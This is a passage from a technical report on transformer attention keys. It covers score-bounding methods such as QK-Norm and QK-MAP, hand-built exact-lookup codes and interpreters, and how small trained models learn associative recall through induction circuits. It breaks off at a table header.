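Without a gain, more than two thirds of the output of a head with d = 64 would come from the wrong items. Modest gains fix this, so the cap matters mainly in designs without them. But gains can't restore the information QK-Norm discards, because they are the same for every token. They can't make attention sharper for one query than for another that points in the same direction, or give a key extra weight because it was originally long. If the gains differ between coordinates, keys that point along the coordinates with larger gains become longer, and the 60-degree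 error becomes possible again.

The effect of discarding length seems to depend on the model and the task. Govindarajan and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Their smallest model classified 72.6% of the validation images correctly with standard attention, 71.6% with a version of QK-Norm used in large vision models, and 73.4% with QUEST. When they trained a larger model with standard attention, the highest attention scores and the lengths of the queries and keys grew rapidly before training crashed. The larger model trained stably with both alternatives, reaching 79.7% with QUEST and 79.0% with QK-Norm. Rescaling only one of the two vectors, as QUEST does, was therefore enough for stability in these runs.

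The evidence for language models is less consistent. On Wikipedia text, a model with 90 million parameters had a test perplexity of 28.9 with standard attention, 28.6 with QK-Norm and 28.5 with QUEST. (Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so lower is better.) The methods ranked differently in Tao and colleagues' 190-million-parameter models, where QK-Norm reached 111.8, QUEST 116.1 and standard attention 122.8. The two sets of values aren't comparable because the training data and evaluation methods differed.

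### Bounding scores while keeping information about length

Tao and colleagues proposed QK-MAP as a way to limit scores without discarding length. It passes the vector x that enters the attention layer through sine and cosine functions with learned frequencies before computing queries and keys:

$$\varphi_r = w_r\cdot x + b_r, \qquad \Phi(x) = (\cos\varphi_1,\,\sin\varphi_1,\,\ldots,\,\cos\varphi_m,\,\sin\varphi_m)$$

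Each of the m phases $\varphi_r$ has its own learned weights $w_r$ and offset $b_r$. Φ(x) always has length √m, because the squares of each phase's sine and cosine add to 1. Lengthening x changes the phases and therefore the direction of Φ(x). The query and key matrices act on Φ(x), while the values still come directly from x. The scores therefore stay within a bound set by those two matrices, however large x becomes, although the matrices can still grow during training. The main experiments also add x to Φ(x), scaled by a learned factor that starts at zero.

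The experiments compared standard attention, QK-Norm and QK-MAP at five model sizes, with matched data and closely matched parameter counts at each size. The table gives the validation loss and, in brackets, the average accuracy in percent on eight question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Standard | QK-Norm | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 2 billion | 4.19 (37.8) | 4.10 (39.9) | 3.98 (39.3) |
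| 370 million | 4 billion | 3.54 (45.4) | 3.52 (45.9) | 3.45 (45.9) |
| 760 million | 8 billion | 3.16 (50.2) | 3.16 (49.6) | 3.13 (49.7) |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 3.09 (51.4) | 3.09 (52.0) | 3.07 (52.1) |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 2.89 (55.9) | 2.90 (55.5) | 2.86 (56.8) |

QK-MAP had the lowest loss at every size, but its lead over standard attention shrank from 0.21 in the smallest model to between 0.02 and 0.03 in the three largest. Its test accuracy wasn't the best at 190 or 760 million parameters. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The 7-billion-parameter models were trained on fewer than three tokens per parameter, far fewer than a released model would be. Standard attention completed training at every size, so these runs provide little evidence about the instability that QK-Norm is meant to prevent.

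In the largest models, Tao and colleagues also inserted relevant sentences into distracting text and compared how much attention the two received from the last token of a question. The ratio of attention on the relevant sentences to attention on the distracting text was highest for QK-MAP and lowest for QK-Norm. This test did not measure whether the answers were right.

The QK-Norm in these experiments also differs from the usual kind in that it rescales the queries or keys of all heads together, as one long vector, so the length within each head can still vary. Swapping the overall key lengths between passages raised the loss of the models with QK-Norm by only 0.00012 nats, but swapping each head's key lengths separately raised it by 0.63 nats, compared with 0.77 for standard attention. The models had evidently learned to use the remaining variation. Rescaling each head separately would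 remove it and might change performance.

It is also unclear whether QK-MAP's lower loss comes from preserving length. The vector that enters its attention layer is already normalised, so its length varies little. QK-MAP also makes queries and keys nonlinear functions of that vector, which a standard head can't do with a single matrix for each. This extra flexibility could lower the loss even if length played no part. Comparing QK-MAP with another nonlinear map that ignores the input's length would help separate the two explanations.

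## How are exact lookups built by hand?

Someone who writes a transformer's weights by hand can choose the keys, and can then prove that attention always selects the right one. A trained head instead computes its keys from whatever a text contains, so they overlap in ways that nobody planned. Researchers mostly write weights by hand to find out which algorithms a transformer can run.

Many of these circuits depend on an operation that Yang and colleagues call index lookup. Each position $i$ holds a requested address $r_i$, its own address $i$, and a value $v_i$. The head has to return the value at the requested address.

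The simplest version uses one-hot addresses. Write $e_i$ for the one-hot vector of address i, and let the residual vector at position i be $(e_{r_i}, e_i, v_i)$. Three matrices then do the whole job:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which copies its input, so the query is the requested address, the key is the position's own address, and the value is the stored number. Suppose position 2 stores a 7, and position 3 stores a 9 and requests address 2. The residual vector at position 3 is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 9), and its query is (0, 1, 0). The dot products with the three keys are 0, 1 and 0, so hard attention returns 7.

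A gap of 1 is too small for a softmax. Even among three positions, the right one would get a weight of only 0.58. (Gaps in hand-built heads are differences between raw dot products here, since a longer query can cancel the division by √d.) The usual fix is to multiply the query matrix by a constant. If the stored values are all 0 or 1, Yang and colleagues raise the gap to ln(8N), where N is the largest number of positions (for 4,096 positions, the gap is 10.4). This keeps the retrieved number within 1/4 of the right value. A feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately, can then round it to exactly 0 or 1.

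Rounding can also make the softmax exact. In 32-bit floating point, $e^{-104}$ rounds to zero, so if every other key's score is at least 104 below the highest, those keys get a weight of exactly zero.

### Four codes for an address

Yang and colleagues also describe three codes that need fewer coordinates than one-hot addresses. The table compares all four codes for addresses 1 to 4,096. The last column gives the factor by which the dot products must be multiplied for a softmax to put a weight of 0.99 on the right address.

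| Code | Coordinates | Smallest gap | Bits of precision | Factor for a weight of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 12.9 |
| Near-orthogonal | 1,731 | at least 0.75 | 1 | 13.0 |
| Layer-norm hash | 4 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 50 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Quadratic | 2 | 1 | 24 | 5.3 |

(The near-orthogonal row assumes random signs and overlaps of at most 1/4.)

Near-orthogonal addresses use the same three matrices as one-hot addresses and behave almost identically. The figure of 1,731 coordinates comes from Yang and colleagues' recipe, whose constants are larger than necessary. According to the packing argument, 533 coordinates would be enough.

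The other two codes use the same few coordinates for any number of addresses. Their keys can't be near-orthogonal, because at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. The quadratic code separates its addresses by length instead, and the layer-norm hash relies on extremely precise arithmetic.

### The quadratic code

In the quadratic code, address j has the key (2j, −j²) and a request for address i has the query (i, 1). Their dot product is

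$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2$$

The i² cancels in the softmax, leaving minus the squared distance between the two addresses, which is 0 for the right address and at most −1 for any other. Before that cancellation, a request for address 5 gives addresses 3 to 7 the scores 21, 24, 25, 24 and 21. The construction applies the distance correction for long keys to points on a line. Each position's input has to supply j² as well as j.

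The nearest addresses have dot products 1 below that of the right address, the next ones 4 below, then 9, and so on, so distant addresses add almost nothing to the softmax's denominator. Without any scaling, the right address gets a weight of at least 0.56 in a text of any length. Multiplying the dot products by 5.3 raises that minimum to 0.99. The theorem that attention must eventually disperse doesn't apply here because it requires keys to stay within a fixed region, and these keys keep growing.

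The key for address j has length j√(j² + 4), which is about 10,000 for address 100 and 16.8 million for address 4,096. As the addresses grow, the keys' directions become almost identical. The cosine between the keys for addresses 100 and 101 is 0.99999998, yet the correct key always scores a full point higher.

The squares eventually become too large to store exactly. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold every integer up to 2²⁴, which is 4,096². The next square, 4,097², is 16,785,409, but only even integers can be stored at that size, so it rounds to 16,785,408. If the computer rounds after each step, a request for address 4,097 gives addresses 4,096, 4,097 and 4,098 the same score of 16,785,408, and the head can't distinguish them. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the squares are exact for all integers only up to 16. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, the limit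 is about 95 million.

Dividing every key by N² would keep the keys short, and the right address would still score highest. But the gap between its score and the next highest would shrink to 1/N², so the scores would have to be multiplied by N² before the softmax to restore it.

### The layer-norm hash

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, needed addresses that a transformer could compute by counting. An attention head counts by attending equally to all positions so far and averaging their values, which are 1 at the positions being counted and 0 elsewhere. Three matches give an average of 0.3 among 10 positions but 0.15 among 20, so the same count produces different averages at different positions.

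A head can also compute 1/i at position i, by averaging a value that is 1 only at the start token. That gives 0.1 at position 10 and 0.05 at position 20. In both places, the first number is three times the second. The layer-norm hash keeps this ratio and discards the rest:

$$\varphi(x) = \text{layernorm}\left(\tfrac{x}{i},\,\tfrac{1}{i},\,-\tfrac{x}{i},\,-\tfrac{1}{i}\right) = \frac{(x,\,1,\,-x,\,-1)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2}}$$

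Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, subtracts a vector's mean and rescales the result to a fixed length. The negated copies make the mean zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the rescaling removes the common factor 1/i. Both positions now have the same vector for a count of 3.

The hash always has length 1, and two hashes have the dot product

$$\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(y) = \frac{xy+1}{\sqrt{(x^2+1)(y^2+1)}}$$

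This equals 1 if x = y and is smaller otherwise, so it is an exact test of equality. It works for any real numbers, not just integers.

The trouble is that the hash squeezes all positive numbers into a quarter turn. Going from 0 to 1 takes up 45 degrees and going from 1 to 2 another 18, while all the addresses above 100 share the last 0.6 degrees. For neighbouring addresses, the gap is

$$1-\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x+1) \approx \frac{1}{2\,(x^2+1)\,\big((x+1)^2+1\big)}$$

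The gap between addresses 100 and 101 is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of 1/(4(T² + 1)²) for integers up to T, so the guaranteed gap shrinks with the fourth power of the largest address.

For a softmax to give address 100 a weight of 0.99 against its neighbours, the dot products would have to be about a billion times larger, so the query and keys would each need a length of about 33,000 instead of 1. Even that wouldn't help in 32-bit arithmetic. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the dot products for addresses 100 and 101 would both round to 1 before being scaled up. Neighbouring addresses already become hard to separate at around address 54.

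Merrill and Sabharwal avoid the problem by assuming average-hard attention, where any lead in score is enough, and numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Layer normalisation normally acts on the whole residual vector, so anything else stored there would change the scale of the hash. They depart slightly from this standard design by letting layers select the four relevant coordinates before normalising. Li and colleagues note that some newer transformers, which normalise what each layer adds to the residual stream, can run the same constructions without this change.

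### Binary addresses in a looped transformer

Another code writes each address in binary, with +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput et al., 2023) uses this code to build a transformer that runs programs. The code needs 12 coordinates for 4,096 addresses. An address then has a dot product of 12 with itself, and its dot product with another address is lower by 2 for each bit that differs.

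Addresses 6 and 7 end in 0110 and 0111, so they differ in one bit. Their dot product is 10 and their cosine is 0.83. Every address has 12 others this close to it. With a million addresses, which need 20 bits, the closest keys have a cosine of 0.9, but the matching key's dot product is still 2 higher than theirs. An exact lookup therefore doesn't require near-orthogonal keys, though they are sufficient.

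Key length matters here too, though far less than in the quadratic code. The keys have length √12, and rescaling them to length 1 would reduce the gap to 1/6. That gap would shrink as the number of addresses N grows, but only in proportion to 1/log₂ N.

The softmax copes well with this code because few addresses are close to the right one. If there are b bits and the dot products are multiplied by s, the weight on the right address is

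$$a_* = \frac{1}{(1+e^{-2s})^{b}}$$

A weight of 0.99 requires s = 3.5 for 12 bits and s = 3.8 for 20 bits. Giannou and colleagues' proof uses a much larger factor, ln(n³/ε), where n is the number of positions and the error is of order ε. For n = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, this factor is about 30.

In one hand-built design, the transformer's output becomes its next input. The input contains a scratchpad for the current calculation, a memory, and a program, and the scratchpad holds a pointer to the memory position that the calculation needs next. Every position has a slot for an address and a slot for a pointer, but memory positions fill only the first and the scratchpad only the second. One matrix serves as both the query and the key matrix, and it adds the two slots together, so the scratchpad's query and key are identical to those of the position it points to.

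To read from memory, the scratchpad attends equally to itself and to the memory position, so it retrieves the average of their two values. If the scratchpad holds a 3 and the memory position holds a 7, the average is 5. A feed-forward layer then doubles the average and subtracts the scratchpad's old value, giving 2 × 5 − 3 = 7, so the scratchpad now holds a copy of the stored value.

Writing uses the same attention pattern. Because the match is mutual, the memory position also retrieves the average, 5, and its feed-forward layer computes 2 × 5 − 7 = 3. Every other memory position matches only itself, retrieves its own value v, and computes 2v − v = v, so its value doesn't change. A flag on the scratchpad ensures that a read changes only the scratchpad and a write changes only the memory.

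This trick requires the two positions to attend to each other. In a language model, positions can't attend to later ones, so only the later of the two could attend to the other.

A feed-forward layer can also add 1 to a binary address, which lets the transformer step through a program line by line. With nine layers and two heads, it can run any program written with only one type of instruction, which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different line if the result is zero or negative. Versions with thirteen layers can invert matrices approximately or train a small neural network. A longer program needs more passes through the loop but no extra layers.

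### Returning the latest value

Unlike a looped transformer, which can overwrite its memory, a language model can only add to its context. If a program stores 7 at address 5 and later stores 9 there, both entries remain in the context with the same key, so average-hard attention would average them and return 8.

Yang and colleagues break such ties with one extra coordinate, which is γ in every query and −1/j in the key at position j. γ is the score gap between the right address and any other. This lowers each score by γ/j, a penalty that shrinks towards the end of the text. If γ = 1 and the program wrote to address 5 at positions 10 and 20, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.05, so the later entry scores higher. Two penalties always differ by less than γ, so a recent entry for the wrong address can't outscore an old entry for the right one.

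However, the lead can be very small. Between positions 1,000 and 1,001 it is only a millionth of γ. For γ = 1, a softmax would need dot products about 4.6 million times larger to give the later of these two entries a weight of 0.99. Using j/n instead of −1/j, where n is the length of the text, gives each position a lead of γ/n over the one before it, which is a thousandth of γ for a text of 1,000 positions.

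Breaking ties by recency can replace most of the address. To attend to the previous position, a head only needs keys that encode whether each position is odd or even. At an odd position, the query gives the highest scores to even positions. All the earlier even positions tie, and the head selects the latest, which is the one just before. A second head attends from even positions to odd ones in the same way.

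Merrill and Sabharwal used recency to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer generates one token per step of the machine, and each token records the symbol written and the direction of movement. The transformer adds up the movements to find the machine's position on the tape, then looks up the latest token that wrote there. A second hash, of a number that decreases along the text, breaks ties between tokens that wrote to the same position.

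The head also retrieves the address it found and compares it with the requested one. If they differ, the machine has never written to the requested address, so the transformer treats it as blank. This check is necessary because an attention head always returns something, even if no key matches.

Li and colleagues turn the context into a log of memory writes. Each entry contains an address and a value in binary, which takes 2w + 3 tokens for w-bit numbers. One attention layer finds the latest entry with the right address, and another moves ahead a fixed number of tokens to read that entry's value. Li and colleagues assume hard attention that breaks ties by choosing the last position, so their keys don't need a recency bonus.

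This design gives the simulated program random access to its memory, which a Turing machine lacks. Simulating a Turing machine can square the number of steps a program takes. With the log, the number of steps grows at most by a factor proportional to the square of the logarithm of the combined input length and running time.

The transformer's width also has to grow in proportion to the same log². Li and colleagues couldn't establish whether a plain transformer of fixed width can do as well. It could use the layer-norm hash to find addresses, but it generates ordinary tokens, so it would have to convert hashes to bits and back. Nobody has shown how a plain fixed-width transformer can do that for whole numbers. The fixed-width constructions from Li and colleagues need either a recurrent layer or reasoning steps that pass on vectors instead of tokens.

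### Percepta's program interpreter

In March 2026, the company Percepta described a transformer that runs ordinary programs using keys with only two coordinates. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains that the model's weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set into which C and C++ programs can be compiled. The transformer writes out the program's execution step by step, using at most five tokens per instruction. It has seven layers, each with 18 heads, and a residual stream of 36 coordinates.

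Some heads use the quadratic code to look up stored values. Others keep running totals by averaging over all positions and multiplying by the number of positions. WebAssembly programs keep intermediate results on a stack, where each instruction adds or removes items at the top. A running total of these changes gives the stack's current height, and a lookup at that height returns the top item.

Tzamos writes that a lookup should return the value most recently stored at an index, and that the heads average the values of tied keys. With only the keys (2j, −j²), a lookup would average old values with new ones stored at the same index. A recency bonus could be added to the key's second coordinate, without needing a third, because the second coordinate of every query is 1. For example, a value stored at index j by token t could have the key (2j, −j² + t/T), where T is larger than the total number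 of tokens.

The two-dimensional keys make the search fast. An ordinary head computes a dot product with every earlier key, so each new token takes longer than the last. But only a key at a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the keys, can have the single highest dot product with a query. In two dimensions, these corners form a ring, and the best match moves around it in order as the direction of the query turns. A computer can therefore find the best match by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million corners.

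The keys (2j, −j²) lie on a parabola, so each one is a corner of their convex hull. Every address therefore has a query that gives its key the highest score, and the recency bonus is too small to change this.

Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, and a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. Three minutes at that speed would produce about 5.4 million tokens, which is consistent with the claim of millions of steps in a single run. If the lookups use indices that large, they need more than 32-bit precision, because the square of an index above 4,096 is no longer always exact at 32 bits.

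The search finds only the highest-scoring keys, so it computes hard attention. The ordinary transformer code in Percepta's post uses a softmax, which agrees with hard attention only if the gaps between the highest score and the rest are large enough. Tzamos suggests approximating the softmax by searching for the k best keys and ignoring the rest. The method also extends to three dimensions, but becomes less efficient as dimensions are added.

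The speed and accuracy figures are Percepta's own. The lookup and the logarithmic search follow from the geometry, so anyone can check them without the company's weights. Li and colleagues' proof separately supports the idea of keeping memory as a log of writes, but it uses different codes and doesn't address speed.

### What hand-built weights leave open

A construction proves that weights for a task exist, and reimplementing it can confirm that they work and measure their speed, but neither shows that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their results don't directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well. Giannou and colleagues think large language models could conceivably contain similar subroutines, but warn that their way of choosing weights has nothing in common with training. Tzamos also leaves open how capable a large model with two-dimensional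 heads would be.

The position codes can also hide part of the computation. If a construction could use any position code, the code could contain the answers, even to problems no computer can solve. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend codes that a computer can calculate quickly.

Measurements of real models give some idea of which codes a trained softmax head could use. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in two Gemma models on a single code file, and the widest they found in any head was 32.74. Giving one of 4,096 addresses a weight of 0.99 requires a spread of about 13 with one-hot keys, slightly more with near-orthogonal keys, 85 with binary addresses, about 90 million with the quadratic code, and about 10¹⁵ with the layer-norm hash. Only the one-hot and near-orthogonal codes would fit within the range those heads used, though one text and two models aren't enough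 to rule out the others.

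## How do small trained transformers learn to look things up?

Nobody chooses the keys of a trained transformer. To find out which keys training produces, researchers use tasks that require a lookup and little else. In associative recall, a model reads a list of pairs and then the first half of one of them, and has to supply the second half. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, give this example:

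A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

The pairs change from sequence to sequence, so the model can't store the answers in its weights. Papers often call the two halves of a pair its key and value. This report calls them the cue and the answer because they aren't the same as a head's key and value vectors.

### Two heads for one lookup

At the final C, a head has to return the content of the position that holds 3. But the token 3 alone contains no information about the C before it, so its key can't match a query for C. A transformer can solve this with two heads in successive layers.

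The first head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token. The position that holds 3 then contains both its own token, 3, and the preceding token, C. The second head computes its keys from the copied token and its queries from the current token. The query at the final C therefore matches the key at the position that holds 3, and the head returns that position's own token. The copied C is the item's address, the current C is the pointer to it, and the 3 is the payload.

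The second head is called an induction head, and it also works on ordinary text. If a story has mentioned Cleo Papadakis once, the same two heads can predict "Papadakis" after the next "Cleo".

### Why one layer isn't enough

In the first layer, a key can depend only on its token and that token's position. Four short contexts show why this is a problem. Each ends with the cue C, and they differ only in the order of the cues and of the answers.

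| Context | Right answer | What the sum must be |
|---|---|---|
| A 2 C 3 C | 3 | a₁ + b₁ > 0 |
| C 2 A 3 C | 2 | a₂ + b₁ < 0 |
| A 3 C 2 C | 2 | a₁ + b₂ < 0 |
| C 3 A 2 C | 3 | a₂ + b₂ > 0 |

Whether a model with one layer, one head and no feed-forward layer scores 3 above 2 depends on the sign of a sum with one term per position, after multiplying through by the softmax's denominator. The query is the same in all four contexts, so each term depends only on that position's token and place in the text. The sum therefore splits into a part a, set by the order of the cues, and a part b, set by the order of the answers. Adding the two positive rows of the table gives a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ > 0, but adding the two negative rows gives the same sum < 0, so no choice of weights can satisfy all four rows.

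A transformer could get around this by using more heads, one for every pair in the list. One head could attend to the second position unless the first holds a cue other than C, another could do the same for the fourth and third positions, and so on.

A simpler remedy is to combine the cue with its answer before the head computes its keys. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a one-layer attention model can learn induction if it has a convolution that mixes each token with the one before. So a single attention layer can do the lookup if another component does this mixing first.

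Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, measured how much a second layer helps. They generated sequences of characters from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that each of a few trigger characters was always followed by the same character within a sequence. These successors were chosen anew for every sequence. A model that looks up a trigger's earlier occurrence can predict its successor from the second occurrence on. Two-layer transformers did so with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, and 95% when the triggers varied. With one layer, accuracy was around 55%. Bietti and colleagues tentatively suggest that a single attention layer has difficulty with interactions between three positions. Lookup involves three such positions, those of the current trigger, its earlier occurrence and the successor.

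### Lookup tables inside the weights

To see how training builds the circuit, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model until each matrix had one recognisable job. They gave every character and every position a random vector with 128 coordinates and froze these vectors, along with several of the matrices. They then interpreted each remaining matrix as a memory of the same kind as Kohonen's, a sum of products of vector pairs:

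$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^{\top}, \qquad v_j^{\top} W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij}$$

The approximation on the right holds if the vectors are nearly orthogonal. Three such matrices are enough for induction. Write $p_t$ for the vector of position t, $e_k$ for the vector of character k, $o_k$ for the vector that predicts k, and R and R′ for the fixed random matrices through which the first and second heads pass what they retrieve. Then

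$$W_1 = \sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^{\top}, \qquad W_2 = \sum_k e_k\,(R e_k)^{\top}, \qquad W_3 = \sum_k o_k\,(R' e_k)^{\top}$$

The first head's scores come from $W_1$, which gives a high score to the position just before the current one. The second head's scores come from $W_2$, which matches a current character k with a position that holds a copied k. $W_3$ turns the character that the second head retrieves into a prediction.

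Multiplying a character's vector by the random matrix R produces a new vector at nearly right angles to the old one, so a position can hold its own character and a copy of the previous one without mixing them up. The vectors can be only nearly orthogonal because 65 character vectors, 65 copies and 256 position vectors have to fit in 128 coordinates.

Gradient descent produces sums of this kind without any special encouragement. For a single matrix W that predicts character k from character z, the gradient of the loss is

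$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\hat p(k\mid z) - p(k\mid z)\big)\; o_k\, e_z^{\top}\Big]$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's prediction and p the true probability. Each step therefore adds products of an output vector and an input vector, weighted by the error in the prediction. If the input also contains irrelevant vectors, such as one for a random position, these occur equally often with every answer and average out.

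### The last part forms first

The parts of the circuit form in a different order from the one they run in. During training, Bietti and colleagues tracked how many of the right pairs each matrix had stored, and they froze some matrices for the first 300 steps to see which ones depended on which.

The output matrix, $W_3$, learned first. It can learn while attention is still spread evenly over the text, because the right answer always appears somewhere in the context and other characters are no more common than usual. When $W_3$ was frozen at its random starting values, the two matrices that control attention learned nothing, because shifting attention to the right position lowers the loss only if the content of that position already favours the right prediction.

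The model learned $W_2$ next. $W_2$ was easier to learn with $W_1$ frozen than $W_1$ was with $W_2$ frozen, although training both together seemed to help. $W_1$ learned to find the previous position much faster in the first 64 positions of the text than in later ones. Bietti and colleagues think this is because a trigger's first occurrence is usually early, and the head only needs to handle that occurrence correctly. They also proved that three gradient steps, one for each matrix in this order, can build the circuit in a simplified setting with unlimited data.

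$W_2$ only stores addresses that were useful during training. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, the trained head mainly attended to characters that followed one of those triggers. When the triggers varied, it responded to any repeated character, but took longer to learn. Models trained on answers that typically follow the trigger did worse on unusual answers, while models trained on randomly drawn answers did well on both typical and unusual ones.

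### Learning with embeddings that overlap

The three-step proof assumes unlimited data and very nearly orthogonal vectors. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case of limited examples and random embeddings that overlap.

Their model has one layer, and they assume an earlier layer has already done the first head's work. It reads L random tokens, one of which is marked by a fixed vector added to the input from which the head computes its keys. The head has to find the marked token, and the model then has to output that token's partner in a one-to-one mapping of the vocabulary. The mapping is the same in every sequence, so the model stores it in its weights. The head uses the full residual vector, so d is both the head dimension and the embedding width.

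Training takes three gradient steps, which update the value matrix, then the attention scores, then the value matrix again. The second step should raise the score of any token with the marker, but because token vectors overlap, it also changes the scores of ordinary tokens. Attention finds the right position if the marker's effect on the scores is larger than these accidental changes.

For a vocabulary of V tokens and N training examples, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the model without a feed-forward layer succeeds if

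$$d^2 \;\gtrsim\; \max\left(V,\; \frac{V^{2/3}\,L^{8/3}}{N^{4/3}}\right)$$

The first term is the capacity limit for storing V pairs in a d × d matrix. The second comes from having to learn where to look, and it dominates when sequences are long. In that case, doubling the sequence length requires either four times as many examples or embeddings about 2.5 times as wide.

Vural and colleagues checked the formula by training models with different vocabularies. With sequences about as long as the vocabulary and roughly V log V examples, the required d² grew as V to the power 2.02, close to the predicted 2. At that rate, d grows in proportion to V, as it would with orthogonal embeddings. With about V to the power 1.5 examples, the measured exponent fell to 1.42, against a predicted 1.33. The agreement is good, but the fits use the width at which accuracy reaches 10% to 15%, whereas the theorem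 is about accuracy close to 100%.

The formula also describes only the start of training. When Vural and colleagues used a standard optimiser for 16 passes over the data, the requirement fell almost to the capacity limit, though more examples and shorter sequences still helped. A separate lower bound shows that part of the requirement is unavoidable for a broad class of methods, but the bound is weaker than the condition above, so the true requirement could be lower.

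The second term comes from the average of the token vectors, which isn't exactly zero. This shared average interferes with learning which keys to prefer, even though a vector shared by all keys cancels in the softmax of a trained head. Vural and colleagues expect that centring the token vectors would reduce this term.

### Where different architectures store the pairs

A model can answer every question correctly without containing the two-head circuit. Arora and colleagues therefore compared both the accuracy of different architectures on associative recall and where each one stores the pairs. They trained small two-layer models from scratch on lists of 32 pairs, with a total vocabulary of 8,192 cues and answers. Besides the transformer, they tested six state space models and related designs, which mostly replace softmax attention with convolutions or a fixed-size state.

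Their test starts with two runs of the same model. The first uses the intact list. The second replaces the cue that the model needs with a different token, so the model can no longer find the answer. They then repeat the second run, but at one position only, they replace the input to the second layer with the vector from the intact run. If the right answer becomes likely again, that position contained the information the second layer needed.

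Restoring the answer's position recovers the right answer if the first layer has already copied the cue there, as in induction. Restoring the final cue recovers it if the first layer has already fetched the answer. If only restoring the original cue works, the second layer must do the whole lookup. The table shows the probability of the right answer, in percent, for models with 256-dimensional residual vectors.

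| Architecture | Intact list | Cue replaced | Restored at original cue | Restored at answer | Restored at final cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
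| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The transformer and Based both store the cue with its answer. Based alternates linear attention with short convolutions, which serve the same function as the previous-token head. Mamba and DeltaNet seem not to use induction, since a single layer computes the answer from the list.

A closer look at Mamba changed that conclusion. Each of its layers applies a convolution over four tokens before the fixed-size state. Arora and colleagues restored only the convolution's output. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to a useful degree, the first layer's convolution carried information about the cue to the position of the next cue, two places later. There the convolution covers both the earlier cue and its answer, so it can pass them to the state together. They count this as induction too, because one component joins the pair and another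 retrieves it. Without a convolution over at least two tokens, Mamba didn't learn the task.

Cues and answers aren't always adjacent in real text, so Arora and colleagues designed a second task, in which a random grammar generates tree-shaped sequences and the distance between a cue and its answer varies. A head that always copies the previous token can't solve it. The transformer and Based still stored the association at the answer. Without its convolutions, Mamba could now learn the task, reaching 93.4%, and it used two layers as a transformer does. Joining the address to the item before the search therefore seems to be a more general solution than the previous-token head, which is the usual example of it.

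### Keys that can be read as codes

The test locates information but doesn't show what the keys look like. In an ordinary head, keys are vectors of real numbers, and no two are exactly the same. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) trained transformers whose keys are much easier to inspect. These models round every coordinate of a query or key to +1 or −1, so a head of dimension 64 has 64-bit keys. Each head returns the value from the latest earlier position whose key is identical to the query, or zero if there is none. This is close to the exact lookups that Li and colleagues and others built by hand.

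Like hard attention, exact matching provides no gradient for training, and at first most queries match nothing. In a language model that used exact matching from the start, no query ever found a match. Brösamle therefore starts with a soft version, which works backwards through the text and gives each key a share of the attention left over from later keys. During training, the score needed for a large share rises until only an exact match can reach it, and the shares then become sharper.

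On associative recall, models with two layers and one head per layer were trained on lists of only 8 pairs, then correctly answered more than 99.5% of the questions about lists of 4,096 pairs. Their codes show that they use the circuit described above, except that in the first layer all the cues in the list have the same key. At least 99.5% of the answers in the list use exactly that code as their query, and since the head always takes the latest match, each of them finds the cue just before it. The keys can have a cosine of 1 in this step because the head chooses among them by recency, much as in the hand-built heads that only need to know whether a position is odd or even.

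In the second layer, the key at each answer identifies the cue before it. For over 99% of the 4,096 possible cues, the key's code was the same in two different lists, whatever the answer was. The three trained models used 4,100, 4,099 and 4,107 different codes, almost exactly one per cue. The second head found the right answer's position in 99.4% to 99.8% of cases, nearly the same as the models' accuracy, so the lookup accounts for almost all of their performance.

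Different codes can still be close together. Two 64-bit codes that differ in one bit have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Exact matching separates them, but a softmax head with these keys would have a score gap of only 0.25.

Brösamle also trained softmax transformers of the same size on this task. They solved it nearly perfectly at 4,096 pairs, with the same circuit but much less concentrated attention:

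| Softmax model | First layer: weight on the preceding cue | Second layer: weight on the right answer |
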